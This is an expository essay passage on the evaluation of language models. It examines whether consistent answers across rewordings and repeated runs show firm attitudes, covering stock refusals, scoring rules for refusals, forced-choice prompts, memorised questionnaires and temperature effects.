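The two studies conflict less if the answer depends on the kind of response effect. Lavine and colleagues studied only the influence of surrounding questions, the effect to which weakly held views seem most susceptible. Even here, some signs of a strong attitude may go with larger effects. *Carryover effects in attitude surveys* reports an experiment with 1,174 respondents and six issues in which preceding questions had larger effects on people whose beliefs were both mixed and important to them. An earlier question can bring more considerations to mind for someone who has thought a lot about both sides of an issue such as euthanasia.

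A careful measure of attitude strength sometimes predicts whether people will answer consistently when a question is changed in certain ways. This relationship is much weaker than Payne's rule, and too weak to infer strength from consistent answers without knowing which changes left the answers the same.

### Steady across wordings, or steady over time?

"Consistency" can also mean that a person gives the same answer months later. Consistency over time and consistency across wordings don't always go together. Koriat and Adiv (2011) note that most attitudes seem very stable in daily life, yet experimenters find them easy to change.

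The evidence linking stability over time to behaviour is much better than the evidence linking consistent answers across wordings to attitude strength. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour. Stability was one of five properties that noticeably increased the correlation. Their average effect was *q* = 0.39, where *q* is the difference between two correlations after a standard transformation. If stability had an effect of that size, centred on the average of 0.38, the correlation would be roughly 0.20 for less stable attitudes and 0.53 for more stable ones.

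*Moderation of cognition-intention and cognition-behaviour relations* (Cooke and Sheeran, 2004) compared seven such properties across 44 studies. Stability over time appeared to matter most, though that conclusion also draws on studies of intentions. *Attitude stability as a moderator* (Conner, van Harreveld and Norman, 2022) reports that only three of the studies tested whether stable attitudes predict behaviour better, and describes the average effect as medium to large.

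With familiar topics, it is hard to tell whether a stable attitude causes behaviour, since years of exercising could produce both a stable liking for exercise and more exercise. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, avoided this problem by using only studies in which people formed an attitude to something new, such as an unfamiliar puzzle or a proposed university exam, and later had a chance to act on it. Across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants, attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were stable and when they came to mind easily. However, they measured stability crudely, by the change in a group's average attitude, which can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions.

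Conner, van Harreveld and Norman asked 909 adults about physical activity twice, four weeks apart, to measure change in each person. Among people whose feelings about exercise were relatively stable, a one-point difference in attitude went with nearly twice as large a difference in later activity as among people whose feelings were less stable (0.167 against 0.089 on their activity scale). The pattern held when they accounted for people's earlier activity.

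In a study with two interviews, the attitude used to predict behaviour is also one of the two answers used to measure stability. To avoid this weakness, the researchers questioned 3,371 people about smoking over four rounds. They measured stability in the early rounds, attitude in the third and behaviour in the fourth. The effect was smaller but still significant.

In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020) analysed data from Florida voters who were interviewed about abortion in early 1999 and again that June. Greater certainty went with more stable answers only among voters without mixed feelings about the issue. Earlier studies had found that among people with very mixed feelings, greater certainty went with more change, possibly because such people are confident of whichever side comes to mind at the time.

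### Nonattitudes

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s over two explanations for why people's answers change over time. Philip Converse analyzed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, people's answers correlated about as strongly across four years as across two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have been weaker over the longer gap. In 1964, Converse proposed that a minority held fixed opinions and that everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. He called these random answers nonattitudes.

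Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that answers varied largely because the questions were vague. If almost everyone has a stable attitude but a vague question measures it badly, answers will vary by about the same amount however far apart the interviews are. Once he corrected for this measurement error, people's attitudes looked much more stable.

The Florida survey shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. In it, 75% of voters gave the same answer on abortion both times. Treat the question as a simple choice between two sides, although the survey also accepted "neutral" and "don't know". Converse's account would fit if half the voters had fixed views and half tossed coins, since the coin-tossers would match themselves half the time. Achen's would fit if every voter had a lasting lean and answered in line with it about 85% of the time, because 0.85² + 0.15² is also about 0.75.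 A third interview would not help, as both accounts predict that about 62% of voters would give the same answer all three times. (Some voters may also simply have changed their minds, and 41 of the 418 switched sides.)

Interviewing each voter ten times would distinguish Converse's account from Achen's. Half the voters would still give the same answer every time if Converse is right, but only about one in five would if Achen is. With voters, the earlier interviews would affect the later ones, but an evaluator can easily run a model a few hundred separate times to see whether its answers to a given prompt split evenly or favour one side. Varying the wording also helps because, as Achen argued, any single question may be a poor one. An average over fifty wordings is a better guide to which side the model's answers favour than one wording is.

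This is an advantage of consistency measures over ordinary surveys, but they establish only the direction of a model's answers and how reliably the model produces them. Achen's correction establishes the same things for people, and a voter whose true lean is perfectly stable might still never act on it.

### Which kind of consistency does a model's score resemble?

Repeated runs of one prompt resemble repeated interviews only superficially. Between two interviews six months apart, a voter reads the news, argues with her family and may have an experience that bears on the issue. If she gives the same answer, her attitude has lasted through all of that. Nothing happens to a model between two separate runs. The closest human equivalent would be to ask someone a question, erase her memory of it and ask again a minute later. That would show how much her answers vary by chance, but not whether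 her attitude lasts.

Repeated questioning can also affect the person answering. Glasman and Albarracín found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when people had reported them several times. A model's answer in a separate run is not affected by its earlier answers.

A paraphrase score is much closer to steadiness across wordings, which Krosnick and Schuman found to be largely unrelated to importance, intensity and certainty. However, their changes went further than most paraphrases, since adding a counter-argument or moving a question can alter what people think about before they answer. They also compared groups of people, whereas an evaluator can give every wording to the same model with no risk that earlier answers influence later ones. Models may also differ from people, and a model whose answer changes under one wording may also change its answer in response to an argument. But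 an evaluator can't use the evidence on stable attitudes and behaviour to support a paraphrase score, because that evidence is about attitudes that lasted for weeks or months.

This gap matters less if people don't store attitudes at all, and some psychologists doubt that they do. Schwarz and Bohner (2001) call attitudes "a hypothetical construct, invented by researchers", and treat them as judgements people make when asked. On this view, a person gives the same answer when the same considerations come to mind each time, and her answer matches her behaviour only under fairly narrow conditions.

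That description fits a model fairly well. Its fifty answers come from the same trained network and nearly the same prompt, so we would expect them to agree. If the account is right, the model's draft of the hospital's guidance on end-of-life care should reflect those answers when the request brings up the same considerations as the fifty questions, such as a dying patient's wishes. The answers may have little bearing on the draft if the request instead brings up staffing, consent forms and legal liability.

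## Can a stock refusal or neutral answer score as a firm view?

Suppose the evaluator puts her fifty wordings of the euthanasia question to a second model. Each time, it replies that thoughtful people disagree, sets out the arguments on both sides and declines to choose. These replies are as consistent as fifty yeses would be, so they will score highly on most consistency metrics. But the model may reply similarly about abortion, gun control and immigration. A stock answer is a refusal, disclaimer or both-sides reply like this one that a model gives to a whole class of questions.

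### How one reply comes to cover many questions

A model that learns in post-training to decline to take sides can do the same on questions it has not seen. This may not take many examples. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites research in which models learned to follow instructions in general from about 13,000 prompts paired with good responses, or even 1,000.

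If the topic triggers the stock answer, rewording the question will not remove it. All fifty wordings mention a dying patient and a doctor, so a model that always recognises the topic will always give the same reply. The consistency score then measures how reliably the model recognises a sensitive topic. A model that would strongly favour euthanasia if it answered would score as high as one with no leaning.

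The reply may not come from the model. Developers can also add standing instructions, a classifier that blocks some requests before they reach the model, or a filter that alters its answers. Timoneda points out that an outsider usually can't tell which step produced a given reply.

Some indirect evidence suggests that subject matter triggers these replies. Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, asked seven models whether people from 205 national and ethnic groups should have rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They counted a reply as hedging if it raised an opposing view without refuting it. Four of the seven models hedged significantly more for some groups than for others when only the group's name changed, though three of those four results were only modestly significant. No model hedged about slavery or torture, and the right to take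 part in elections produced the most hedging.

Wording also affected the answers. All the models hedged more when the question began "Given their history", and some endorsed a right more clearly when asked whether a group should be denied it. Rewording a question can therefore trigger or prevent a stock answer if it changes how controversial the question sounds, though swapping in near-synonyms probably doesn't.

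### Ten issues, two scores

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on ten issues. On eight of them, it gives a stock neutral answer under every wording. On the other two, it takes a side but reverses itself when the wording changes. The model's consistency score is 80% if she counts the stock answers and 0% if she leaves them out.

More generally, let *s* be the share of issues that get a stock answer, and let *c* be the share of the remaining issues on which the model is consistent. Then

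score with stock answers counted = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*,

while the score without them is just *c*. If *s* is 0.8, a model that always reverses itself when it takes a side scores 0.8, and one that never does scores 1. A ranking of models by this score could largely reflect how often each of them declines to answer.

### How often current models decline

Timoneda fixed the study's design in July 2026, then tested six systems, each from a different developer, in 7,500 conversations. In most conversations, a scripted user first revealed a view on the topic, such as being strongly against abortion. The user then asked a direct question ("So should abortion be legal?") and pressed twice for a straight answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 classified the replies. Both were also among the systems tested, but the main results held with either judge alone. A both-sides reply counted as a refusal unless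 the system presented the balance as its own view.

| System | Abortion | Catalan independence | Climate change | Pineapple on pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 96% | 0% | 2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 35% | 0% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 75% | 0% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 16% | 8% |

The table shows the share of answers that were refusals. When the user had revealed nothing beforehand, which is how most consistency tests work, every system except GPT-5.5 refused the abortion question at least 98% of the time. If a refusal counts as an answer, those five systems had a repeat agreement of at least 0.96. An evaluator who treated that agreement as a measure of attitude strength would credit all five with a very firm view on abortion.

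### What to do with the refusals

Researchers have tried several rules for scoring refusals. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, put questions on 20 topics to ten models, five times each. The answers run from −1 to +1, with neutral at 0, and every question also offers "Refused" as an option. The reliability score for a question is

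1 − (average distance between pairs of answers) ÷ 2.

Kour and colleagues give a refusal the value 0.5*i*, where *i* is the imaginary unit. This places it half a unit off the line on which the other answers lie. For a pair of answers, a change from neutral to refusal lowers the score by 0.25, and a change from +1 to refusal lowers it by about 0.56. Keeping refusals distinct from neutral opinions seems sensible, but five refusals lie at zero distance from one another, so they get a perfect score of 1, just as five strong agreements do.

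In the same study, Kour and colleagues treat refusals as neutral when they measure how opinionated a model is. They also measure how much a model's answers vary across the questions on a topic. They note that a model can't be inconsistently neutral on these scales. A model that answers "neutral" to every question will therefore always look consistent.

But refusals and neutral answers can't explain every high reliability score. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score, 0.99, when the researchers asked for an answer without any reasoning. It gave a usable answer at least 97% of the time on every topic and was the most opinionated of the ten models.

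Leaving refusals out can instead make a model look extreme on the basis of a few answers, as in the study's results on abortion. GPT-4 Turbo had an average position of −1.00, the most pro-choice value possible, but that average included only 9% of its answers, or about nine of 100 (20 questions asked five times each). The rest were presumably refusals, since the model had no formatting failures. Counting them as 0 would change its average to about −0.09 and make it the least pro-choice of the ten models instead of the most.

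Timoneda excludes refusals from the main analysis, but also reports results with every refusal scored at 5, the midpoint of a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal). The study measures how far a system's answer moves with each of the four steps from a strongly conservative user to a strongly liberal one. A system that gives everyone the same answer would score zero on this measure.

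| System | Refusals left out | Refusals scored at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

When DeepSeek took a position, its average answer was 0.09 for strongly conservative users and 8.21 for strongly liberal ones, the widest range of any system. Yet it looks steadier than GPT-5.5 when refusals are scored at 5, the midpoint. This scoring can also make a system look less steady. Gemma refused nearly half the time when climate sceptics asked about climate change but hardly ever when other users did, so scoring refusals at 5 raises its movement on that topic from 0.20 to 0.69.

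Neither rule is satisfactory. Leaving out answers that took no position means that DeepSeek's 1.53 rests on a quarter of its answers. When Timoneda filled in the missing answers with extreme values, DeepSeek's result could range from −2.04 to 2.76, compared with 0.32 to 1.08 for GPT-5.5. The midpoint rule assumes that refusals don't lean either way, which may be slightly wrong. In a check on an earlier GPT release, the two judges set aside 555 answers, nearly all as refusals. Timoneda had scored 208 of these by hand at 6 or 7, slightly in favour of legal abortion.

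The midpoint is also a misleading sign of a weak attitude. People with weaker feelings are more likely to move to a middle option when an interviewer offers one, but a model's refusal may reflect its training rather than how strongly it favors one side.

An evaluator can avoid choosing between these rules by reporting separately how often the model declines and how consistent it is when it answers. In the ten-issue example, she would report that the model declined on eight issues and was inconsistent on the other two.

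### Forced choice

Researchers have also tried to prevent refusals by telling the model it must choose. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues examined this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), using the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements and offers four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice.

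Röttger and colleagues first gave the test to ten models without forcing them to pick an option. Four models never picked one, and the newer of two GPT-3.5 versions did so for only one of the 62 statements. Even the model that picked options most often failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 95 emphasized that the model could not express an opinion and 63 presented arguments for both sides, but only 6 were outright refusals to answer.

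The researchers then pressed the models to choose, using prompts that ranged from a plain instruction to pick an option to a warning that the user's grandmother would otherwise die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 almost never did, and the Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt included a threat. A forced-choice study therefore leaves out some models almost entirely, and its results for the others depend on the prompt used to force a choice.

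The forced answers were also often inconsistent. Röttger and colleagues tried ten almost identical wordings, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". The newer GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements (37%), and a version of Mistral 7B did so on 14. The researchers did not test the rewordings without the forcing prompt, but if GPT-3.5 had kept giving its disclaimers, an evaluator who counted them as answers would have found it almost perfectly consistent.

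This does not prove that the disclaimers hid a lack of firm views. Someone who would normally stay out of an argument might choose almost at random when told to pick a side, and the choice would not predict what they do when left alone. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to, conclusions about the model based on that side are hard to justify.

Forced choice can still reveal an overall direction. Both models stayed in the test's left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, although their exact positions moved a long way. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the test on the grounds that a fixed format makes large comparisons practical, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. But it also says the format misses much of what models express in open-ended answers. And a model's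 overall direction on the 62 statements can be stable even if its views on many of them are weak.

### When neutrality is the commitment

A defender of consistency metrics can reply that a refusal may itself express a firm view. A judge who never tells journalists what she thinks about abortion may be consistent because she strongly believes that judges should stay out of politics. A model's refusals could likewise express firm disapproval of assistants taking sides.

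Some developers aim for neutrality. According to Timoneda, OpenAI's published rules for its models include the heading "Don't have an agenda", and Anthropic scores its models on even-handedness. Timoneda also describes neutrality as a position on how to handle political speech.

The reply seems right, but it changes what the attitude is about. The judge's silence is evidence of her view of judging but reveals little about her view of abortion. In the ten-issue example, the eight neutral answers would be evidence of one attitude, towards taking sides, rather than eight attitudes towards the issues themselves. That attitude would count as strong only if it also lasted, resisted argument and influenced what the model does.

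The wording of a reply is only a rough guide to whether a model is committed to neutrality. Timoneda's judges treated "both sides have real merit" as a position if the system presented it as its own assessment, and as a refusal if the system attributed every view to other people. This separates a moderate opinion from a deflection, but a model could be trained to say either. The distinction can also be hard to apply. When the user had expressed no preference about pineapple on pizza, the two judges together classified 90% of DeepSeek's answers as refusals, while GPT-5.5 alone classified only 18% that way.

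### Does the neutrality extend beyond the question?

A model committed to neutrality should stay neutral even when nobody asks for its opinion. An evaluator could ask for one essay in favour of legal euthanasia and another against it, then have readers judge whether the model argued both cases equally well. Writing a one-sided essay on request would not in itself break a rule of neutrality. Anthropic's evaluation similarly asks a model to argue opposite positions in paired prompts. The evaluator could also ask for advice on behalf of an undecided patient and check whether the reply steers him. If the model can use a search tool, she could ask for a reading list on assisted dying and count the sources on each side.

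Neither Timoneda nor Kour and colleagues ran tests of this kind, and Kour and colleagues warn that a model's stated opinions may not carry over to its advice. But in an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored what the models wrote about abortion before the direct question. Gemma refused all 900 times when asked whether abortion should be legal, but its earlier replies to strongly liberal users had leaned liberal, averaging 6.04, 6.54 and 7.03 before returning to about 5. DeepSeek also refused most of the direct questions, but by the last of the user's four statements, its replies had averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. At least some of this neutrality therefore seems to depend on the models being asked directly.

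Neutrality should also not depend on who is asking. Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in 3% of its answers to everyone else. Its refusals on Catalan independence did not vary in this way, so they fit a general rule of neutrality better than its abortion answers do.

In the study by Kour and colleagues, the GPT models also refused much less often when they had to write out their reasoning before answering. A refusal that disappears when a model reasons first is poor evidence of a considered policy, though the instruction to reason may itself have encouraged the models to answer.

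Finally, an evaluator can check whether a model's reason for staying neutral on one issue also predicts when it stays neutral on others. When users pressed Gemma about abortion, it responded that the question had no objective answer. Whether pineapple belongs on pizza has no objective answer either, but Gemma usually took a side on that, so its stated reason can't fully explain its neutrality. A rule about political controversy would fit better, since Gemma also refused every question about Catalan independence and access to guns. That rule fits DeepSeek less well, because DeepSeek refused 76% of the time on abortion but only 35% of the time on Catalan independence.

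Developers may have covered both of these familiar controversies in training. Kour and colleagues leave open whether training a model to be neutral on one topic makes it neutral on others. An evaluator could test this with an invented dispute, such as one between two fictional towns over who may use a river, and a factual question about a sensitive topic, such as whether euthanasia is legal in the Netherlands. A model that stays neutral where people reasonably disagree should answer the question about Dutch law but not take sides between the towns. If it picks a town but answers the legal question with a list of arguments for and against euthanasia, its neutrality probably depends on the topic.

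## Can memorised questionnaire answers look like settled views?

A model that takes a side may be repeating an answer it learned together with the question. Psychologists' questionnaires and philosophers' dilemmas appear on many web pages, often next to the scoring rules or the usual verdict, and pretraining probably covers many of those pages. An evaluator who borrows such a question could get the same answer fifty times just because the model memorised it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a broader worry, which Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data.

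### Wording, scoring key and approved answer

Suppose a well-known questionnaire asks how far people agree that doctors should never end a patient's life. A model could have learned:

- the wording, so that it can finish the sentence from the first few words;
- the scoring key, which might count agreement as a sign of traditional values;
- the approved answer, meaning the one that most texts on the question endorse, or that raters rewarded in post-training.

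A paraphrase test can detect memorised answers only if they depend on the exact wording, in which case rewording the sentence should make the answers vary. But the scoring key and the approved answer depend on the sentence's meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. A model that has learned only that one is supposed to disagree with a statement will therefore disagree with all fifty versions of it.

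### Do models know the questionnaires?

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires that researchers often give to models: the Big Five Inventory (personality), the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad (traits such as narcissism). The table shows the results averaged over the four.

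| Task | Average model | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item from its number (similarity of meaning, up to 1) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | None that is clear |
| Name the trait an item measures (accuracy score, up to 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 with five traits |
| Say how many points each answer earns (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 on a five-point scale |
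| Pick the answer that earns a given score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is strong, especially for the personality and values questionnaires, but the average result doesn't support this for the wording of the items. The baseline of 0.32 comes from comparing each item with a short description of the trait it measures, so the typical model's reconstructions were no closer to the original items than such a description.

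GPT-5 is an exception. An automated judge rated its versions of the personality items 5.74 out of 6 for similarity to the originals, but its versions of the values items only 2.77. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have near-perfect recall of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with a similarity of 0.95, but it refused 97% of the requests, so the figure comes from only about three answers. A model that refuses to recite an item may still have memorised it.

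The evidence on the scoring key is much stronger, although it may not be evidence of memory. One personality item reads "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and anyone who understands the sentence can guess that it measures extraversion. Understanding an item is as much of a problem for the evaluator as remembering it, because either would let a model produce a coherent profile unrelated to how it behaves. However, Han and colleagues told the models which score to aim for, and did not test whether models use this ability when simply asked for their answers.

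*GenPT* (2026) later extended the finding to projective tests, in which a person describes an ambiguous image and a psychologist interprets the description. Its questions for the models included which card of the Thematic Apperception Test a picture came from and which trait psychologists use it to assess. The study reports strong evidence of contamination at all three levels it tested.

A model may not remember a text that was in its training data. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, compared medical sentences from a public training set with sentences published later. Models trained on that set classified both groups equally badly and did not prefer the original sentences to paraphrases. These were small, older models, and the task had nothing to do with values. The paper also cites evidence that reliable memorisation takes a hundred or more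 exact repetitions. A popular questionnaire could easily exceed that number, but a single medical abstract probably would not.

### The "correct answer" effect

Researchers noticed suspiciously uniform answers well before they measured contamination. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave a version of GPT-3.5 the materials from 14 psychology studies, running each study about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. In six of the studies, at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a central question. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion almost as uniformly as people answer 2 + 2. All 1,030 runs said it was wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. In a replication project with nearly 7,000 human participants, 17% said pushing him was permissible.

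Some of this uniformity came from the order of the options. When the scale of political views ended with "strongly conservative", 99.6% of runs chose that answer. When Park and colleagues reversed the scale, 99.3% chose "strongly liberal", which was now last. Repeat agreement would be about 0.99 either way. Six of the nine uniform answers stayed the same when the order was reversed. One of these, the answer about the trolley, also stayed the same when the prompt asked the model to answer as people of various ages, races and religions.

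Memory of published results does not obviously explain even those six. In one study, shoppers say whether they would travel to a distant shop to save money. People are typically more willing to go for a saving on a cheap item than for the same saving on an expensive one. GPT-3.5 did not reproduce this pattern and almost always chose to go in both cases, although it might have learned the economist's view that both deserve the same answer. Park and colleagues list three possible causes of the effect (the training data, post-training, and OpenAI's changes to the model's inputs or outputs) and do not choose between them.

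Newer models also give near-uniform answers to some familiar dilemmas. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested four OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025. One question was whether to pull a lever that diverts a trolley from five people to one. When the prompt described the situation in full, the models said yes in 94% to 100% of runs. GPT-4o never said yes to pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, under any of four prompts. But the reasoning model o3 gave mixed answers when the prompt described the footbridge, saying yes in 43% of runs, saying no in 27% and refusing in the rest.

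In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), assistants' answers to survey questions about short descriptions of people varied less between samples than human answers did, while base models' answers varied more. If text memorised in pretraining were enough to make answers uniform, the base models' answers should be uniform too. Post-training therefore probably contributes to the uniformity, although the comparison is rough because the base models gave so many invalid answers.

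### Separating recall from a general evaluation

An evaluator can look for memorisation by asking questions that a stored answer would not fit. Suppose the model's answers support legal euthanasia on the grounds that adults may make decisions about their own lives.

| Test | Example | Result that would favour memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written items | Should a patient be able to name a friend who may later decide for her? | Answers are steady on published questions but vary on new ones that are equally clear |
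| Reversed items | "The law should forbid it" in place of "the law should allow it" | The model agrees with both statements |
| Unfamiliar cases that turn on the same principle | May a lone sailor refuse rescue? | Answers about euthanasia are steady, but answers about the sailor vary or contradict the principle |
| Changes of detail that should change the answer | The patient has not asked to die | The model still says yes |

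Reversed items are the easiest to write but reveal the least. Himmelreich reworded the lever question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. o3-mini passed, going from 100% yes to 0%. GPT-4o-mini dropped only from 100% to 91%, so its apparently perfect consistency came largely from repeating "yes". It usually answered "no" to the footbridge question, which suggests a learned link between the lever dilemma and "yes" more than a habit of agreeing with everything. But a model that has learned the approved verdict, or how the questionnaire scores reversed items, will also pass this test.

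Newly written items are hard to make comparable to the old ones. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, had people compare moral analyses by six models with analyses by non-experts. On 12 cases from published datasets, no model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any of five aspects. On 12 new cases, several models were significantly worse at identifying what mattered morally. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the new cases also mixed the relevant facts in with many irrelevant ones, which would make them harder even for a model that had memorised nothing.

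The form of the task also matters. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reused dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. GPT-5.4 scored 68% against those lists when it wrote an open-ended analysis, but when it wrote its own list, it captured 88% of the philosophers' points. A poor result on new cases may therefore reflect how the question was asked. To isolate memorisation, an evaluator would need old and new items of the same length, difficulty and format.

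A model might also fail only partly on new items. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work by Kim and Lee, who trained a model on past rounds of a large American social survey. The model predicted people's missing answers well, but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey. A model's own answers about euthanasia might similarly extend to new questions, but less consistently the further those questions are from its training data.

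For unfamiliar cases, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes generating short stories that combine each kind of moral concern with each of several social settings. The evaluator then checks whether the model still identifies the same moral features after changes that should not matter. Evaluators could use this method to test a principle in many settings that no textbook discusses. A model that had learned a very general rule could still pass, but its "memorised answer" would then be hard to distinguish from an evaluation.

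The most informative changes to a question are probably those that should alter the answer, because an ordinary consistency score never gives a model credit for changing its answer. Himmelreich similarly contrasts genuine reasoning with a default, which does not respond to the features of the case. GPT-4o's answers do respond to the difference between pulling a lever and pushing a person, but that contrast is famous, so the model could have learned both verdicts. A less familiar change, such as adding that the five people can easily step off the track, would be a better test.

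*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* found that models' judgements depended on the case. In a hospital dilemma, for instance, models gave low moral ratings to using one person's organs to save others, but higher ratings to moving badly injured patients into intensive care. This is evidence against the models applying a single stored rule such as "save the most lives", but they could still have learned a separate verdict for each option.

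Models can also change their answers when they shouldn't. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A rigidly memorised answer or a firm view would not change that much.

### Learned answers can still be strong attitudes

Even proof that a model learned an answer from its training text would not show that the attitude is weak. People learn many of their values from parents, teachers and friends. A nurse may first memorise the rule about patients' consent for an exam, and twenty years later refuse to break it when a surgeon tells her to. The belief in daily toothbrushing that McGuire studied also came from other people but gave way easily, so the source of the two attitudes does not explain why one is stronger.

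The origin of an answer is even less informative for a model, since all its answers depend on training. The evaluator needs to know how widely the model applies what it learned. If it supports euthanasia only when a question resembles the ones in its training data, its fifty answers are little evidence of how it will respond elsewhere. If it applies the same evaluation to new cases, maintains it when given counterarguments and reflects it in the hospital's guidance, then having learned the answer from a questionnaire is no reason to call the attitude weak.

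Models can also be very consistent on material they are unlikely to have memorised. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts from January to March 2025 to reduce overlap with training data, then asked four models who was at fault. On a sample of 200 posts, with 15 runs each, GPT-4.1's answers had an average normalised entropy of 0.043, on a scale from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (all five verdicts equally common). The average would be about the same if seven posts in ten got the same verdict in every run and the rest got a different verdict in just one run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly as consistent, at 0.055.

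Memorised answers to those particular posts therefore can't fully explain the models' consistency. But new posts resemble thousands of older ones, so the models may still have learned how the forum usually judges certain kinds of quarrel.

One result in the study also supports consistency measures. The more a model's verdict on a post varied between repeated runs, the more often it changed when the researchers edited the post, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed only 7.5% of verdicts, which is about what repeated runs alone would produce. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. The retellings also removed the forum's vocabulary, so some verdicts may have depended on recognising a familiar kind of post as well as on what happened in it.

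## How much consistency comes from sampling settings and training?

Memorisation makes a model's answers to particular well-known questions more consistent. The temperature setting and post-training can do this for almost any question, including those unrelated to values.

### Temperature

Suppose a model leans only slightly toward "yes" on the euthanasia question, giving that answer a probability of 0.55. The table shows the model's repeat agreement at five temperatures, calculated with the formula.

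| Temperature | Chance of a yes after rescaling | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 0 (always the top answer) | 1 | 1 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the software raises each probability to the power 1/0.1, or 10. The odds of a yes therefore rise from 0.55/0.45, or 1.222 to 1, to 1.222¹⁰, or about 7.44 to 1. The chance of a yes is then 7.44/8.44 = 0.88, and repeat agreement is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79.

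That is close to 0.82, the score of a model that says yes 90% of the time at a temperature of 1. If two studies use different temperatures, a difference in repeat agreement between them may reflect only the settings.

Avoiding low temperatures does not prevent a model from repeating one answer, because its probabilities can already be extreme. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. The model's probability for A was about 2.5 million times its probability for B. Reducing that ratio to 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

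### Temperature zero on a real server

Repeated runs of the same prompt at temperature zero often produce different texts, although they should produce the same one. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

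The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The evaluator's results can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

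Thinking Machines Lab then used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation but takes it from Thinking Machines Lab, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Rounding can change the output only where two tokens are almost exactly tied. A one-word answer about euthanasia will rarely be affected. A model that reasons at length before it answers has many more tokens at which a tie could occur, and one different word early on could lead to a different argument and perhaps a different answer. (The Feynman test had reasoning switched off.)

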